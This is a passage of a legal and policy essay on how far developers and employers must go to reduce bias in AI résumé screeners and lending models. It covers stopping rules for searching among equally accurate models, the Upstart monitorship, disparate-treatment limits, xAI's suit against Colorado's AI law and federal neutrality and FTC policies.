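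Failing to hide names is also hard to defend if testing shows that they affect the result. Suppose a filter costs $20,000 a year and each added interview is valued at $1,000. The filter would cover its cost if it gained the protected group 20 interviews, or a tenth of a percentage point. The employer should store group data separately so that it can still compare selection rates. It also shouldn't assume that hiding names is enough, since other clues and biased ratings could still produce the whole nine-point gap.

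An instruction to be fair costs almost nothing, so an employer may as well try one. But Karvonen and Marks's 2025 results make it difficult to argue that an untested instruction is enough.

If tests of a scoring model reveal a large unjustified gap, the developer should at least try reweighting or a training constraint. Free software makes this practical. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used fairness toolkits, and found that 37.9% of them corrected bias by changing the data and 17.2% by adjusting the outputs. Because these projects had already chosen to use such tools, the figures are evidence that the methods are feasible but don't show that they are customary. Separate cut-offs for each group have the best experimental record, but a court could hardly fault an employer for declining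 a method that might be illegal.

Edits to activations are probably too new for a court to require them of every developer, but a developer that can edit its own model and knows that its instructions have failed has less excuse for not trying them. Whether a developer should pay for new expert ratings depends largely on how many customers share the cost, as with Precaution B.

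## When may a developer stop looking for a fairer model?

A developer that has tried the standard corrections can always train another version of its model that might have a smaller selection-rate gap. Each attempt costs money, and later attempts usually achieve less. Under the Hand formula, the developer may stop once the next attempt would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. This test is hard to apply because the developer cannot know what an attempt will achieve before paying for it.

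### Equally accurate models

Model multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate but differ in other respects, including their effects on groups. It occurs because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. Training also involves random choices, such as which records the model learns from, so running the same procedure twice usually produces different models.

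The table compares two versions of the résumé screener. Each assesses 1,000 applicants from each group, and 300 people in each group are suitable.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group advanced (suitable) | 300 (210) | 280 (196) |
| Protected group advanced (suitable) | 210 (147) | 230 (161) |
| Mistakes about both groups | 396 | 396 |
| Selection-rate gap | 9 points | 5 points |

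Each version is wrong about 396 of the 2,000 applicants, and in each group, 70% of the people it advances are suitable. An employer that checked only accuracy would have no reason to prefer Version 2.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists. They think developers are unlikely to find this "less discriminatory algorithm" unless they look for it. There is less room to reduce the disparity if the original model rarely makes mistakes, because the developer has few errors to redistribute.

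Even a perfectly accurate screener has a gap if base rates differ, but Laufer and colleagues calculated that this limit matters only for extremely accurate models. For less accurate models, some set of decisions would be just as useful to the firm and have no gap, although a developer might have no practical way to train a model that makes them. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. A firm with full information about its applicants could still efficiently come very close to the smallest possible gap. The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model is therefore a weak reason to stop looking for a fairer one.

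### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that firms using predictive models in employment, housing and credit should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms before deployment. In a disparate-impact case, the firm would have to prove at the second step that it had made such a search. Claimants could still win at the third step by finding an alternative the firm missed.

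The practical case for this is strong. Developers already compare many candidate models to find the most accurate one, and they can compare selection rates at the same time. Rejected applicants usually lack the data, money and computing power to make these comparisons, although Cen and colleagues have proposed a method to help them.

The legal case for a duty to search is weaker. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), an abridged version of the article, traces that duty to *Robinson v. Lorillard*, in which the Fourth Circuit required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact. The *Uniform Guidelines* of 1978 made a reasonable search for alternatives part of validating a hiring test, and in 2006 the Eighth Circuit still treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. But in 1975 the Supreme Court left it to the complaining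 party to show an alternative, and Congress largely adopted that framework in 1991. When Black and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on a duty to search for fairer algorithms. A judge could more easily accept a search as evidence in an employer's favor than rule against an employer for not searching.

The proposal is nevertheless useful in negligence law, because it describes what a careful search would involve. The firm would collect or infer data on applicants' groups, measure disparities before and after launch, look for alternatives, and have a process for deciding when to adopt one. It would also record why it stopped looking.

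Black and colleagues suggest that a firm shouldn't be able to use money already spent on a model as an excuse if it would never have deployed that model had it considered disparate impact from the start. They also suggest that a firm should make any improvement that pays for itself, follow practices that independent research has found effective and other firms have carried out, and spend more when the disparity is more severe. A strict cost-benefit test treats severity differently. If every percentage point is worth $200,000, closing one point of a nine-point gap is worth the same as closing one point of a two-point gap, and the larger gap justifies more spending only because there are more points to close.

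### The objection that the search never ends

Critics object that a developer could search forever, because there might always be a fairer model to find. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 complaint from a financial services blog that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Official guidance has not settled the matter. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, and in 2023 it wrote that an alternative is not ruled out just because it costs somewhat more.

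Hays and colleagues answer the objection with a stopping rule. Suppose the developer repeats a training procedure that involves some randomness and keeps the fairest acceptable model so far. It may stop when

expected fall in the gap from one more model ≤ c / b

where c is the cost of training and testing one more model, and b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. This is the marginal Hand formula applied to a search. The developer doesn't have to prove that no fairer model exists, only that looking for one is no longer worth the money.

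In the running example, b is $200,000 per percentage point for each year of use. The developer should keep retraining until the expected gain from another retraining falls to 0.005 points if it costs $1,000, or 0.05 points if it costs $10,000.

These figures assume that one employer uses the model for one year. Across ten similar employers, a gain of 0.01 points would be worth $20,000 a year and justify even the $10,000 retraining.

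The expected gain from retraining is an average over possible outcomes. An expected gain of 0.01 points might mean a one-in-50 chance of finding a model that is half a point better. Most retrainings would then achieve nothing, so a run of failures would not by itself show that the developer should stop.

The rule takes b as given, so a developer that wants to stop early has an incentive to choose a low value. An outsider can partly check this by working backward from the decision to stop. If a developer stopped when another $1,000 model would have cut the gap by an expected 0.05 points, it valued a one-point reduction at less than $20,000, a tenth of the value in the running example, and would have to defend that valuation.

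### Estimating the gain from another model

To use the rule, the developer has to estimate the benefit of a model it hasn't trained. Hays and colleagues split the expected gain into two parts:

expected gain = chance that the next model beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

The algorithm sets an upper limit on each part and multiplies the limits. The improvement can't exceed the remaining gap, so the algorithm uses that gap as the limit on improvement unless the developer can justify a lower one.

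The chance of an improvement falls as the number of models grows. If a developer trains 61 models in the same way, each is equally likely to be the fairest, so the last one has about a 1.6% chance of beating the other 60. But a developer whose first 60 models were unluckily bad would have a better chance than that. It might also check its results after every model and stop at whatever moment looked most favorable. The algorithm allows for both problems by using a higher limit that holds at every stage of the search with 95% confidence. After *t* models, where *t* is at least two, the limit is

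1 − ((t − 1) / 0.05 + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))

The next table applies this formula to a search in which the best screener so far still has a six-point gap.

| Models trained | Limit on chance of improvement | Limit on expected gain | Value at $200,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 2.63 points | $527,000 |
| 60 | 11.3% | 0.68 points | $136,000 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.44 points | $89,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.06 points | $12,000 |

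The limits fall slowly, so the developer may have to train many models. If the gap stays at six points, it would need about 1,200 models to meet the algorithm's condition for stopping. At $10,000 per retraining, that would cost $12 million, ten times the yearly harm from the entire remaining gap. The developer can cut the number of models by more than half if it can justify assuming that models become rarer as their gaps approach zero, but the search would still cost far more than it could gain.

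A court should therefore not require this kind of proof when training is expensive. Reasonable care depends on what a developer should expect from the next model, and a sensible estimate from earlier results may be enough even without 95% confidence. The algorithm is more useful when training costs almost nothing. Hays and colleagues trained about four million small models for an estimated $165, or 0.004 cents each.

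### The credit and housing results

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets, predicting income, employment and mortgage outcomes. They compared white people with everyone else, and used three common types of model: logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. For each combination, they trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples of 3,000 records. They used the complete datasets to calculate the true gain from continuing the search, which a real developer could not know.

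The models differed much more in fairness than in accuracy. The largest and smallest selection-rate gaps were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. In most cases, choosing the model with the smallest gap would have reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was random forests trained on mortgage data, where it might have reduced accuracy by about five points.

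After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gain was tiny after fewer than ten. The algorithm usually continued for tens of models after the true gain no longer justified continuing, and for longer on the mortgage data.

Sixty models is not a safe number for every developer. Commercial lenders may train on millions of records, which would probably make their models more alike and each one more expensive to train, so they might have reason to stop sooner. A developer whose procedure produces more varied models might have to keep looking longer.

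The guarantee also depends on conditions that a real search may not meet. The developer has to fix its training procedure in advance and draw every model from it independently. If it uses each result to decide what to try next, as developers normally do, the guarantee no longer applies. The algorithm also relies on the assumption that the gaps, which the developer measures on a limited sample, don't become misleading in certain ways as the search proceeds. That assumption often failed in the experiments. The true gain should have exceeded the algorithm's limit in at most 5% of searches, but it exceeded the limit in 38% of searches with random forests on the employment data. On the mortgage data, it never exceeded the limit with any of the same three types of model. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to how they simulated the searches and expect the assumption to hold in practice.

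### Gains that disappear on new applicants

When a developer tests 100 models and picks the one that scores as fairest, that model's score is partly luck. Suppose the developer tests each model on 2,000 applicants from each of two groups, and a model selects 30% of one group and 24% of the other. Chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. Comparing models on the same applicants reduces this noise, but seldom enough to detect a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

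Laufer and colleagues measured how much of the improvement persists on new data. They trained up to 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. On the income dataset, the chosen model's gap on new data was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's, depending on the type of model and the search method. The random forests also became more useful by the study's measure, but logistic regression became less useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search produced no statistically significant improvement.

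The search often missed the fairest model. On the income data, 73% of searches with decision trees selected the model that later proved fairest, but only 30% to 37% of searches with random forests did. On the German data, about 1% of searches succeeded, which is no better than picking one of 100 models at random.

A careful developer will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer than the one it deployed. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model might be evidence that a firm knew of an alternative and refused to use it. That inference would be reasonable if the developer's tests had shown a clear advantage for the rejected model. Without such a result, penalizing the developer would only encourage it to train fewer models or keep worse records.

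A developer can reduce the problem by holding back some data during the search and testing only the final model on it. If the smaller gap disappears in that test, the search achieved less than it seemed to, and the developer shouldn't claim the smaller gap as a benefit.

### How much accuracy can a firm refuse to give up?

The stopping rule covers only models that meet the firm's business needs. A firm can shorten its search by defining those needs so strictly that almost no alternative qualifies. The online lending platform Upstart and an independent monitor disagreed about how strictly to define them.

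In December 2020 Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model, after two advocacy groups raised concerns about its use of borrowers' education. The model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. Relman Colfax found several fairer alternatives by trying different combinations of the model's inputs and adjusting its training settings. Black and colleagues, two of whom had advised one of the advocacy groups, report that the search took almost two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the model.

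According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not its test for an acceptable loss of accuracy. The monitor estimated a range of uncertainty around the original model's performance. If an alternative model's score fell within that range, the monitor presumed that it would serve Upstart's business equally well. Upstart instead measured the difference in performance between the two models and the uncertainty in that difference.

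The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the original model has an error score of 1,000, with a range of 990 to 1,010, and the alternative scores 1,006. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within the range. But if the alternative did about six points worse in every round of testing, Upstart could reasonably call the loss real. The monitor replied that a real loss may still be too small to matter in practice.

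Upstart argued that its business depended on investors who were sensitive to accuracy. The monitor acknowledged that a court might require an alternative to be exactly as accurate as the original, but warned that firms would then rarely adopt fairer models. The original was optimized for accuracy, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse. The monitor also thought that a court might require firms to give up more accuracy than the monitor had recommended.

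One useful check is how much lost accuracy a firm tolerates elsewhere. Some lenders consider a model acceptable until its performance falls by more than 5%. Relman Colfax suggested that such a lender may not be able to argue plausibly that a similar loss is unacceptable when the change would reduce a disparity. The comparison is imperfect, since a lender might tolerate deterioration only because rebuilding the model is expensive, but the lender would then have to explain the difference.

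In a negligence case, a court could avoid much of this dispute by comparing costs. In the running example, each point of precision lost costs the employer, in wasted interviews, about a tenth of what each point of the gap costs applicants. Unless worse hires are very expensive, the employer should accept some loss of accuracy to narrow the gap, even if the loss is statistically significant. The dispute is harder to avoid in a disparate-impact case, because the alternative has to meet the employer's need.

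Upstart also limited when it would use its most advanced method, a newer debiasing technique for reducing disparate impact. It agreed to look for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's, but it planned to use the technique only when that ratio was below 80%, citing operational costs. After Precaution A, the screener in the running example has a ratio of exactly 80%, so Upstart's policy would require a search but not the newer technique. The remaining gap would still cost applicants $1.2 million a year. A ratio is convenient for deciding when to start a search, but it is a poor measure of how much the search is worth.

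### Looking somewhere else

Retraining the same model 100 times teaches a developer a lot about one method but nothing about the others. Hays and colleagues suggest that when further retraining isn't worthwhile, the developer should work on other parts of development instead. They add that a regulator might fault a developer that trained a million models when 100 would have done nearly as well.

Retraining can't remove some causes of bias. Biased performance ratings, for example, would distort every version of the screener until the developer corrected them or chose something else to predict, such as a measured result of the work. Changing the target doesn't always require new data. Black and colleagues describe models trained on tax records whose disparities fell when researchers had them predict how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a taxpayer had cheated.

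The developer can also try other types of model. Samad and colleagues call this a "horizontal" search, as distinct from tuning a single type. They compared five common types on 2021 mortgage data, and recommend such a comparison as a cheap early step for firms with limited resources. If a random forest has a six-point gap and a simpler model has a four-point gap at similar accuracy, switching will achieve more than retraining the forest many more times.

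Collecting more information about applicants might help the screener identify suitable people it now misses, which would benefit the employer as well as the applicants. The employer's gain could cover some or all of the cost of collecting the information, and only the net cost would count as a burden.

The stopping rule needs adjusting for projects like these. It considers one more model at a time, which works because the gains from repeating a fixed procedure can only shrink. But correcting old ratings may not reduce the gap at all until experts have reviewed hundreds of employees, and may then reduce it substantially. A developer that judged the project by the first day's gain would never begin. The developer should compare the cost of the whole project with its total expected gain, and start with the project that offers the largest expected gain for the money.

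Sometimes the best alternative is not to use the model. Black and colleagues warn that the possibility of finding a fairer algorithm shouldn't excuse a fundamentally flawed one, and that a non-algorithmic method may reduce disparities more. Suppose a hand-scored skills test identified suitable applicants as well as the screener does, but reduced the gap from six points to two. If the test cost $300,000 a year more than the screener and prevented $800,000 of harm a year, an employer that kept the screener would be negligent under the Hand formula, even with a certificate showing that further retraining was pointless.

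### When the search has to start again

Black and colleagues expect a firm that has stopped looking for a fairer model to search again whenever it retrains its model, sees a change in disparate impact, or has reason to think that research offers better methods.

Those conditions can change even if the model does not. Applicants' backgrounds, the jobs on offer and the wording of résumés shift over time, which is known as drift. A screener that had a four-point gap at launch might have an eight-point gap two years later because a new training program has changed how people in the protected group describe their experience. The models the developer rejected at launch might now perform better than the one it chose, and it can retest them with little effort if it kept them.

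Laufer and colleagues describe a firm that has two models that look identical before launch and picks one arbitrarily. Data from real applicants later suggest that the other would have been fairer. The firm wasn't careless when it chose, because nothing available at the time distinguished the models. But the new data are good evidence about which model to use from now on, and a firm that ignored them would have difficulty defending its continued use of the first model as reasonable.

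A developer may also have to resume its search when costs change. If the price of retraining falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the stopping point in the running example falls from 0.05 to 0.005 points. A developer that reasonably stopped when another model would have brought an improvement of 0.01 points should then resume. It might also have to resume if it gained many new customers, since each improvement would help more applicants.

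A developer does not have to search continuously for a fairer model. It can monitor selection rates with little effort and investigate when they change by more than chance would explain. It should also search during each planned update, as Upstart did when it strengthened its testing before every new version. Otherwise a firm that updates its model every six months could always dismiss a fairer alternative because it was compared with a model the firm no longer uses.

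## Can reducing bias itself break the law?

Some corrections treat people differently because of a protected trait, which is disparate treatment. Suppose the employer in the running example closes its gap by advancing reference-group applicants who score at least 70 and protected-group applicants who score at least 65. A reference-group applicant with a score of 68 could sue under Title VII and would probably win. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that claimants from majority groups must meet the same standard as everyone else.

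An employer that only counts how many people it advances from each group runs almost no risk of breaking the law by doing so. Most bias mitigation falls somewhere between counting and setting separate cut-offs for each group, and two earlier Supreme Court decisions help show where.

### The firefighters' exam and the admissions ruling

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough for any of the 15 open posts. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

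The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.59, far below four-fifths, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

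Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In New Haven, the firefighters had already studied for months and taken the exams. By analogy, an employer is in much the same position as New Haven if it runs this year's applications through a new model because it dislikes the racial results of the first screening. Retraining the model before next year's applicants apply would instead count as designing a test.

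In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the programs relied on stereotypes and had no "logical end point". The decision rests on the Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, and on Title VI. It did not interpret Title VII, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Titles VI and VII use much the same language. A screener that added points for race would therefore be hard to defend.

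The ruling didn't settle whether an institution may adopt neutral criteria partly because of how they affect different groups. In 2024 the Court declined to review a Fourth Circuit decision upholding a new admissions policy at a selective public high school in Virginia, though two justices would have heard the case. The school board had dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school, partly to increase diversity, but every applicant faced the same criteria.

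### From counting to separate cut-offs

Measuring outcomes by group is the safest step. Calculating selection rates doesn't change who gets an interview, and the Uniform Guidelines tell employers to keep the necessary records. The main danger is that recruiters might see an applicant's group while making decisions, which is another reason to store the data separately.

Choosing among neutral models partly for their effects is also fairly safe if the firm does it before launch. Of the two equally accurate screeners compared earlier, the one with the smaller gap advances 20 more protected-group applicants per thousand and 20 fewer reference-group applicants. One of those 20 reference-group applicants could cite *Ricci* to argue that the developer chose the model because of race. But each model applies the same rule to everyone, and nobody had earned an interview under the rejected model. Title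 VII also makes employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it would be strange if adopting one voluntarily were illegal.

Using protected traits in training is harder to classify. Reweighting and training constraints use each past employee's group, but the finished model never receives an applicant's group. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, argued that many such methods don't discriminate against anyone. Kim reasoned that a developer who uses race to find and remove an unfair disadvantage takes away nothing white applicants were entitled to, and so needs no special justification. Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argued more narrowly that using race to decide which other information a model should consider is not always disparate treatment. Jason Bent instead defended fairness constraints as a lawful form of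 affirmative action, a position the 2023 ruling greatly weakened.

The best argument against Kim's view comes from computer science. In 2018 Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova trained a model on invented hiring data in which hair length was irrelevant to the job but differed between men and women. When they limited the gap in hiring between the sexes, the model began to score applicants with long hair higher. It hired some long-haired men and rejected short-haired women whom it would have hired without the limit. Although the model never received anyone's sex, it was using hair length as a proxy to favor women.

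Kim's argument therefore works better for some corrections than for others. A constraint removes an error if it stops a screener from marking down netball captains, but adds one if it makes the screener reward captains who are no better at the job. A developer should check which inputs gained influence, since equal selection rates alone can't show whether the constraint removed an error or added one.

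The activation edits that Karvonen and Marks tested move every résumé toward the midpoint between two groups, so they are closer to hiding names than to adding points. A challenger could still object that the direction of the adjustment depends on the race or sex the résumé suggests.

Using a protected trait in individual decisions has the best experimental record of any method for reducing bias, but it also carries the most legal risk. In the United States, section 703(l) of Title VII has since 1991 forbidden employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to state employment agencies that had ranked test takers only against others of their own racial group. A court could easily treat a résumé screener as an employment-related test, even though it is not a traditional exam.

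The limits are looser for age and disability. Section 703(l) covers neither trait. Federal age discrimination law lets an employer favor an older worker over a younger one, and people without disabilities can't sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act for being treated less favorably than disabled people. The act also requires some different treatment, such as extra time on a test. Cases about race are therefore not a good reason for a developer to leave a disability gap uncorrected.

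### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026 to block SB 24-205, which required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six claims: two about speech, two about interstate commerce, one about vagueness and one about equal protection. The commerce claims concern the law's reach beyond Colorado and the cost of changing a model nationwide. The other four bear on whether a government can require bias mitigation at all.

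In its first speech claim, xAI argues that building a model is an expressive act, like designing a video game or choosing what appears on a social network. It says Colorado's law would have forced it to retrain or constrain Grok to promote the state's views on fairness, and would have denied users Grok's unaltered answers. It also calls the law content based, because the duty applied to outputs about jobs and loans but not to outputs about protein folding or computer code.

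One reply to xAI is that a score an employer uses to reject applicants is part of a hiring decision. The Supreme Court observed in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, even though the sign consists of words. xAI says that employers can use Grok to screen résumés. xAI's argument is stronger where retraining a general-purpose model would also change its answers to people who aren't using it to make decisions about anyone.

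xAI further alleges that every way of taking reasonable care would require changing the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning. That is an overstatement. A developer can test a model, warn customers and restrict its uses without altering it. xAI's consumer terms already forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people, while its terms for businesses contain no such express ban.

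The second speech claim is that the required disclosures compelled xAI to talk about discrimination. A similar argument has had little success so far against a California law on disclosing training data, where a court had already denied xAI an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

### Is "reasonable care" too vague?

xAI calls the terms "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" "undefined and uncertain". Violations carried penalties of up to $20,000 each, and the attorney general alone would have decided whom to sue. The complaint also borrows a phrase from the admissions ruling to argue that rebalancing a model has no "logical end point", so a developer could never know when it had done enough.

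If an undefined duty of reasonable care were unconstitutional, much of negligence law would be open to the same objection. Courts have applied the standard to drivers, doctors and barge owners for generations without a list of required precautions. Colorado went further than the common law by specifying steps that would create a presumption of reasonable care. Hays and colleagues' stopping rule also shows that a search for fairer models can have an end point, although the rule depends on a disputed estimate of what closing the gap is worth.

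However, courts demand more precision from laws that regulate speech, so this claim partly depends on the first one. Some of xAI's smaller complaints are also fair. A developer had to notify the attorney general after a "credible report" of discrimination, and the company reasonably wondered whether one consumer's complaint would count. Because SB 24-205 did not specify a measure of bias, a developer could have worked to equalize error rates and then faced a claim about selection rates.

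### Does preventing disparities compel discrimination?

SB 24-205 exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI says this left it with an unconstitutional choice between keeping Grok as it was, and risking liability for any disparate impact, and building a system to increase diversity, which would be exempt.

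The exemption was narrower than that. Expanding a pool suggests advertising jobs more widely, so the exemption would not obviously have covered a screener that preferred some applicants already in the pool. It also only permitted such efforts and did not require them. But Colorado had not defined diversity or historical discrimination, and the statute contained no findings to justify treating people differently by race, so a court might well have struck the exemption down. It could perhaps have left the rest of the law in place.

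The United States joined the case on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first litigation against state AI regulation. The Justice Department (2026) objected to the exemption and, more fundamentally, to requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impacts.

Its reasoning, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, is that an AI system's outputs will inevitably differ between groups, and the law made deployers monitor those differences and take corrective action before any court had found them unlawful. Deployers who feared liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, making "demographic calibration" the standard for compliance. On this view, the law pressures companies to discriminate intentionally in order to avoid liability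 for unintended discrimination.

A firm that can't tell which gaps are justified may decide that eliminating all of them is cheaper than defending any, and the quickest way to eliminate them is often to use race or sex directly. Gao and colleagues found that many newer language models favor Black names, which suggests that overcorrection is possible, although they did not establish the cause.

The Justice Department argues as if Colorado would have punished every disparity, but the statute covered only unlawful differences and set no numerical target. A deployer could also have responded to a disparity by removing an input that didn't predict job performance, which requires no preference for anyone. In 2015 the Supreme Court acknowledged that disparate-impact liability could lead to quotas, but it upheld such liability under the Fair Housing Act and told courts to require proof that a specific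 policy had caused the disparity. Taken to its conclusion, the department's argument would also threaten the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII.

Colorado has not yet argued its side in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated on November 16, lists no answer from the state and no ruling on any constitutional claim. Defending the law was already awkward for the attorney general, who had called it "really problematic" in 2025.

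### Where the lawsuit stands

The parties agreed to the pause in enforcement. Magistrate Judge Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, approved the agreement on April 27 because it would save time and money, without assessing whether xAI was likely to win. The order also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189.

xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Until 14 days after the court rules on that request, the attorney general may not investigate or penalize alleged violations, and Chung's wording doesn't limit this protection to xAI. Violations that occur during the pause stay protected afterward. In late October, Crenshaw was still commenting on an interim draft of the rules. If Colorado adopted final rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file. SB 26-189 could therefore take effect on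 January 1 without being enforceable for weeks or months.

The replacement law removes the duty of reasonable care, so xAI would have to rewrite much of its complaint. Its claim that "reasonable care" is vague no longer applies, and the Justice Department can't easily argue that a disclosure law forces anyone to calibrate outputs. The claim about compelled disclosures is the most likely to survive, since developers still have to describe their training data and known limitations. The court may never decide whether a state can impose a duty of care against AI bias.

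### Neutrality rules and accuracy claims

Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, also constrains developers that sell to the federal government. It directs agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of ideology, and describes DEI as including the manipulation of how outputs represent race or sex.

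In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Agencies must obtain basic documentation, such as acceptable use policies and model cards, and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. A vendor that loses a contract for noncompliance may have to pay the cost of replacing its model. The policy does not cover ordinary scoring models or private customers.

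Testing a model for bias doesn't violate these principles, and neither does stopping it from marking down women, since the order also condemns discrimination by race or sex. A hidden instruction to advance equal numbers from each group would be much riskier. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by documenting the error they found and how they corrected it.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy that would also cover private sales. It would treat companies as deceptive if they secretly steered a model's outputs toward goals users did not expect. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), this would apply even if a company was trying to comply with antidiscrimination law. The FTC singled out Colorado's law and suggested that federal law might override such statutes where the two conflict.

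The proposal drew strong objections. EPIC (2026), the privacy group that had complained about HireVue, said it was false to suggest that companies might deceive consumers by complying with state AI laws. A joint comment hosted by EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the policy would exceed the agency's powers and violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. xAI, coming from the opposite political side, had made a similar objection to Colorado.

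Even if the FTC adopts the policy, a developer can comply through clear, conspicuous and repeated disclosure, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains. The developer of the résumé screener could tell employers that it corrects for biased performance ratings. An employer that wants the best workers would have little reason to feel deceived.

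### Collecting the data needed to find bias

In Europe, even measuring bias can create legal risk. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing data about ethnicity, health, religion and several other sensitive traits without a specific legal basis. Sex and age are not on that list, so a developer can compare a model's results for men and women more easily than for different ethnic groups.

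Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, prevent reuse, keep the data from other parties and record why they needed it. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A careful developer would keep the aggregate results, which it may need years later to prove what it tested. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to other AI systems.

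American lenders face a similar obstacle because Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race. Lenders can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the estimates are often wrong for individuals, which makes small gaps between racial groups harder to measure.

### What legal risk adds to the burden

Under the Hand formula, a realistic legal risk increases the burden of a precaution. Suppose lawyers think Precaution A, retraining the screener without proxies, has a 2% chance of leading to a $3 million judgment for reference-group applicants. That adds $60,000 to its $200,000 cost, and the $260,000 total is still far below the $600,000 of harm it avoids.

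This calculation probably overstates the burden. If the burden includes everyone's costs, the judgment mostly moves money from the firm to the applicants, so only the legal expenses and any real harm to those applicants should count.

The formula can't justify a precaution that the law forbids. Separate cut-offs might cost $10,000 and close the whole nine-point gap, worth $1.8 million a year, but a court couldn't call an employer negligent for refusing to use them, because section 703(l) prohibits them. The employer would still have to explain why it rejected lawful alternatives. Legal risk is no excuse for failing to compare selection rates, and it is a weak excuse for failing to hide names or to consider the fairer of two equally accurate models before launch. It is a stronger excuse for not using training constraints, and a developer that declined to use them on specific legal advice would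 have a reasonable defense.

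## Who answers for a biased decision, and how would fault be proved?

Two firms usually contribute to a biased rejection, and each can blame the other's choices. Suppose the résumé screener advances 60% of the reference group and 49% of the protected group at the cut-off its developer recommends. The ratio of these rates is 0.82, which just passes the four-fifths rule. An employer with too many applicants then raises the cut-off, and the rates fall to 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70. The employer made the change and never recalculated the rates, but the developer could have predicted that busy employers would raise the cut-off and could have tested the screener at several settings.

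### Who can take which precaution

| | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Choose the training data and what the model predicts, compare groups at several cut-offs, correct the model | Decide whether the tool suits the job, ask for the developer's results, test the tool on its own applicants |
| During use | Warn customers about limitations, combine results from many customers, improve later versions | Set the cut-off, write any prompts, compare selection rates, give recruiters the time and authority to overrule scores |

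The division of responsibility between developer and employer depends on the product. An employer that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it takes over most of the developer's precautions. An employer that buys a product it can't modify can still count how many applicants it advances from each group, and it can stop using the product.

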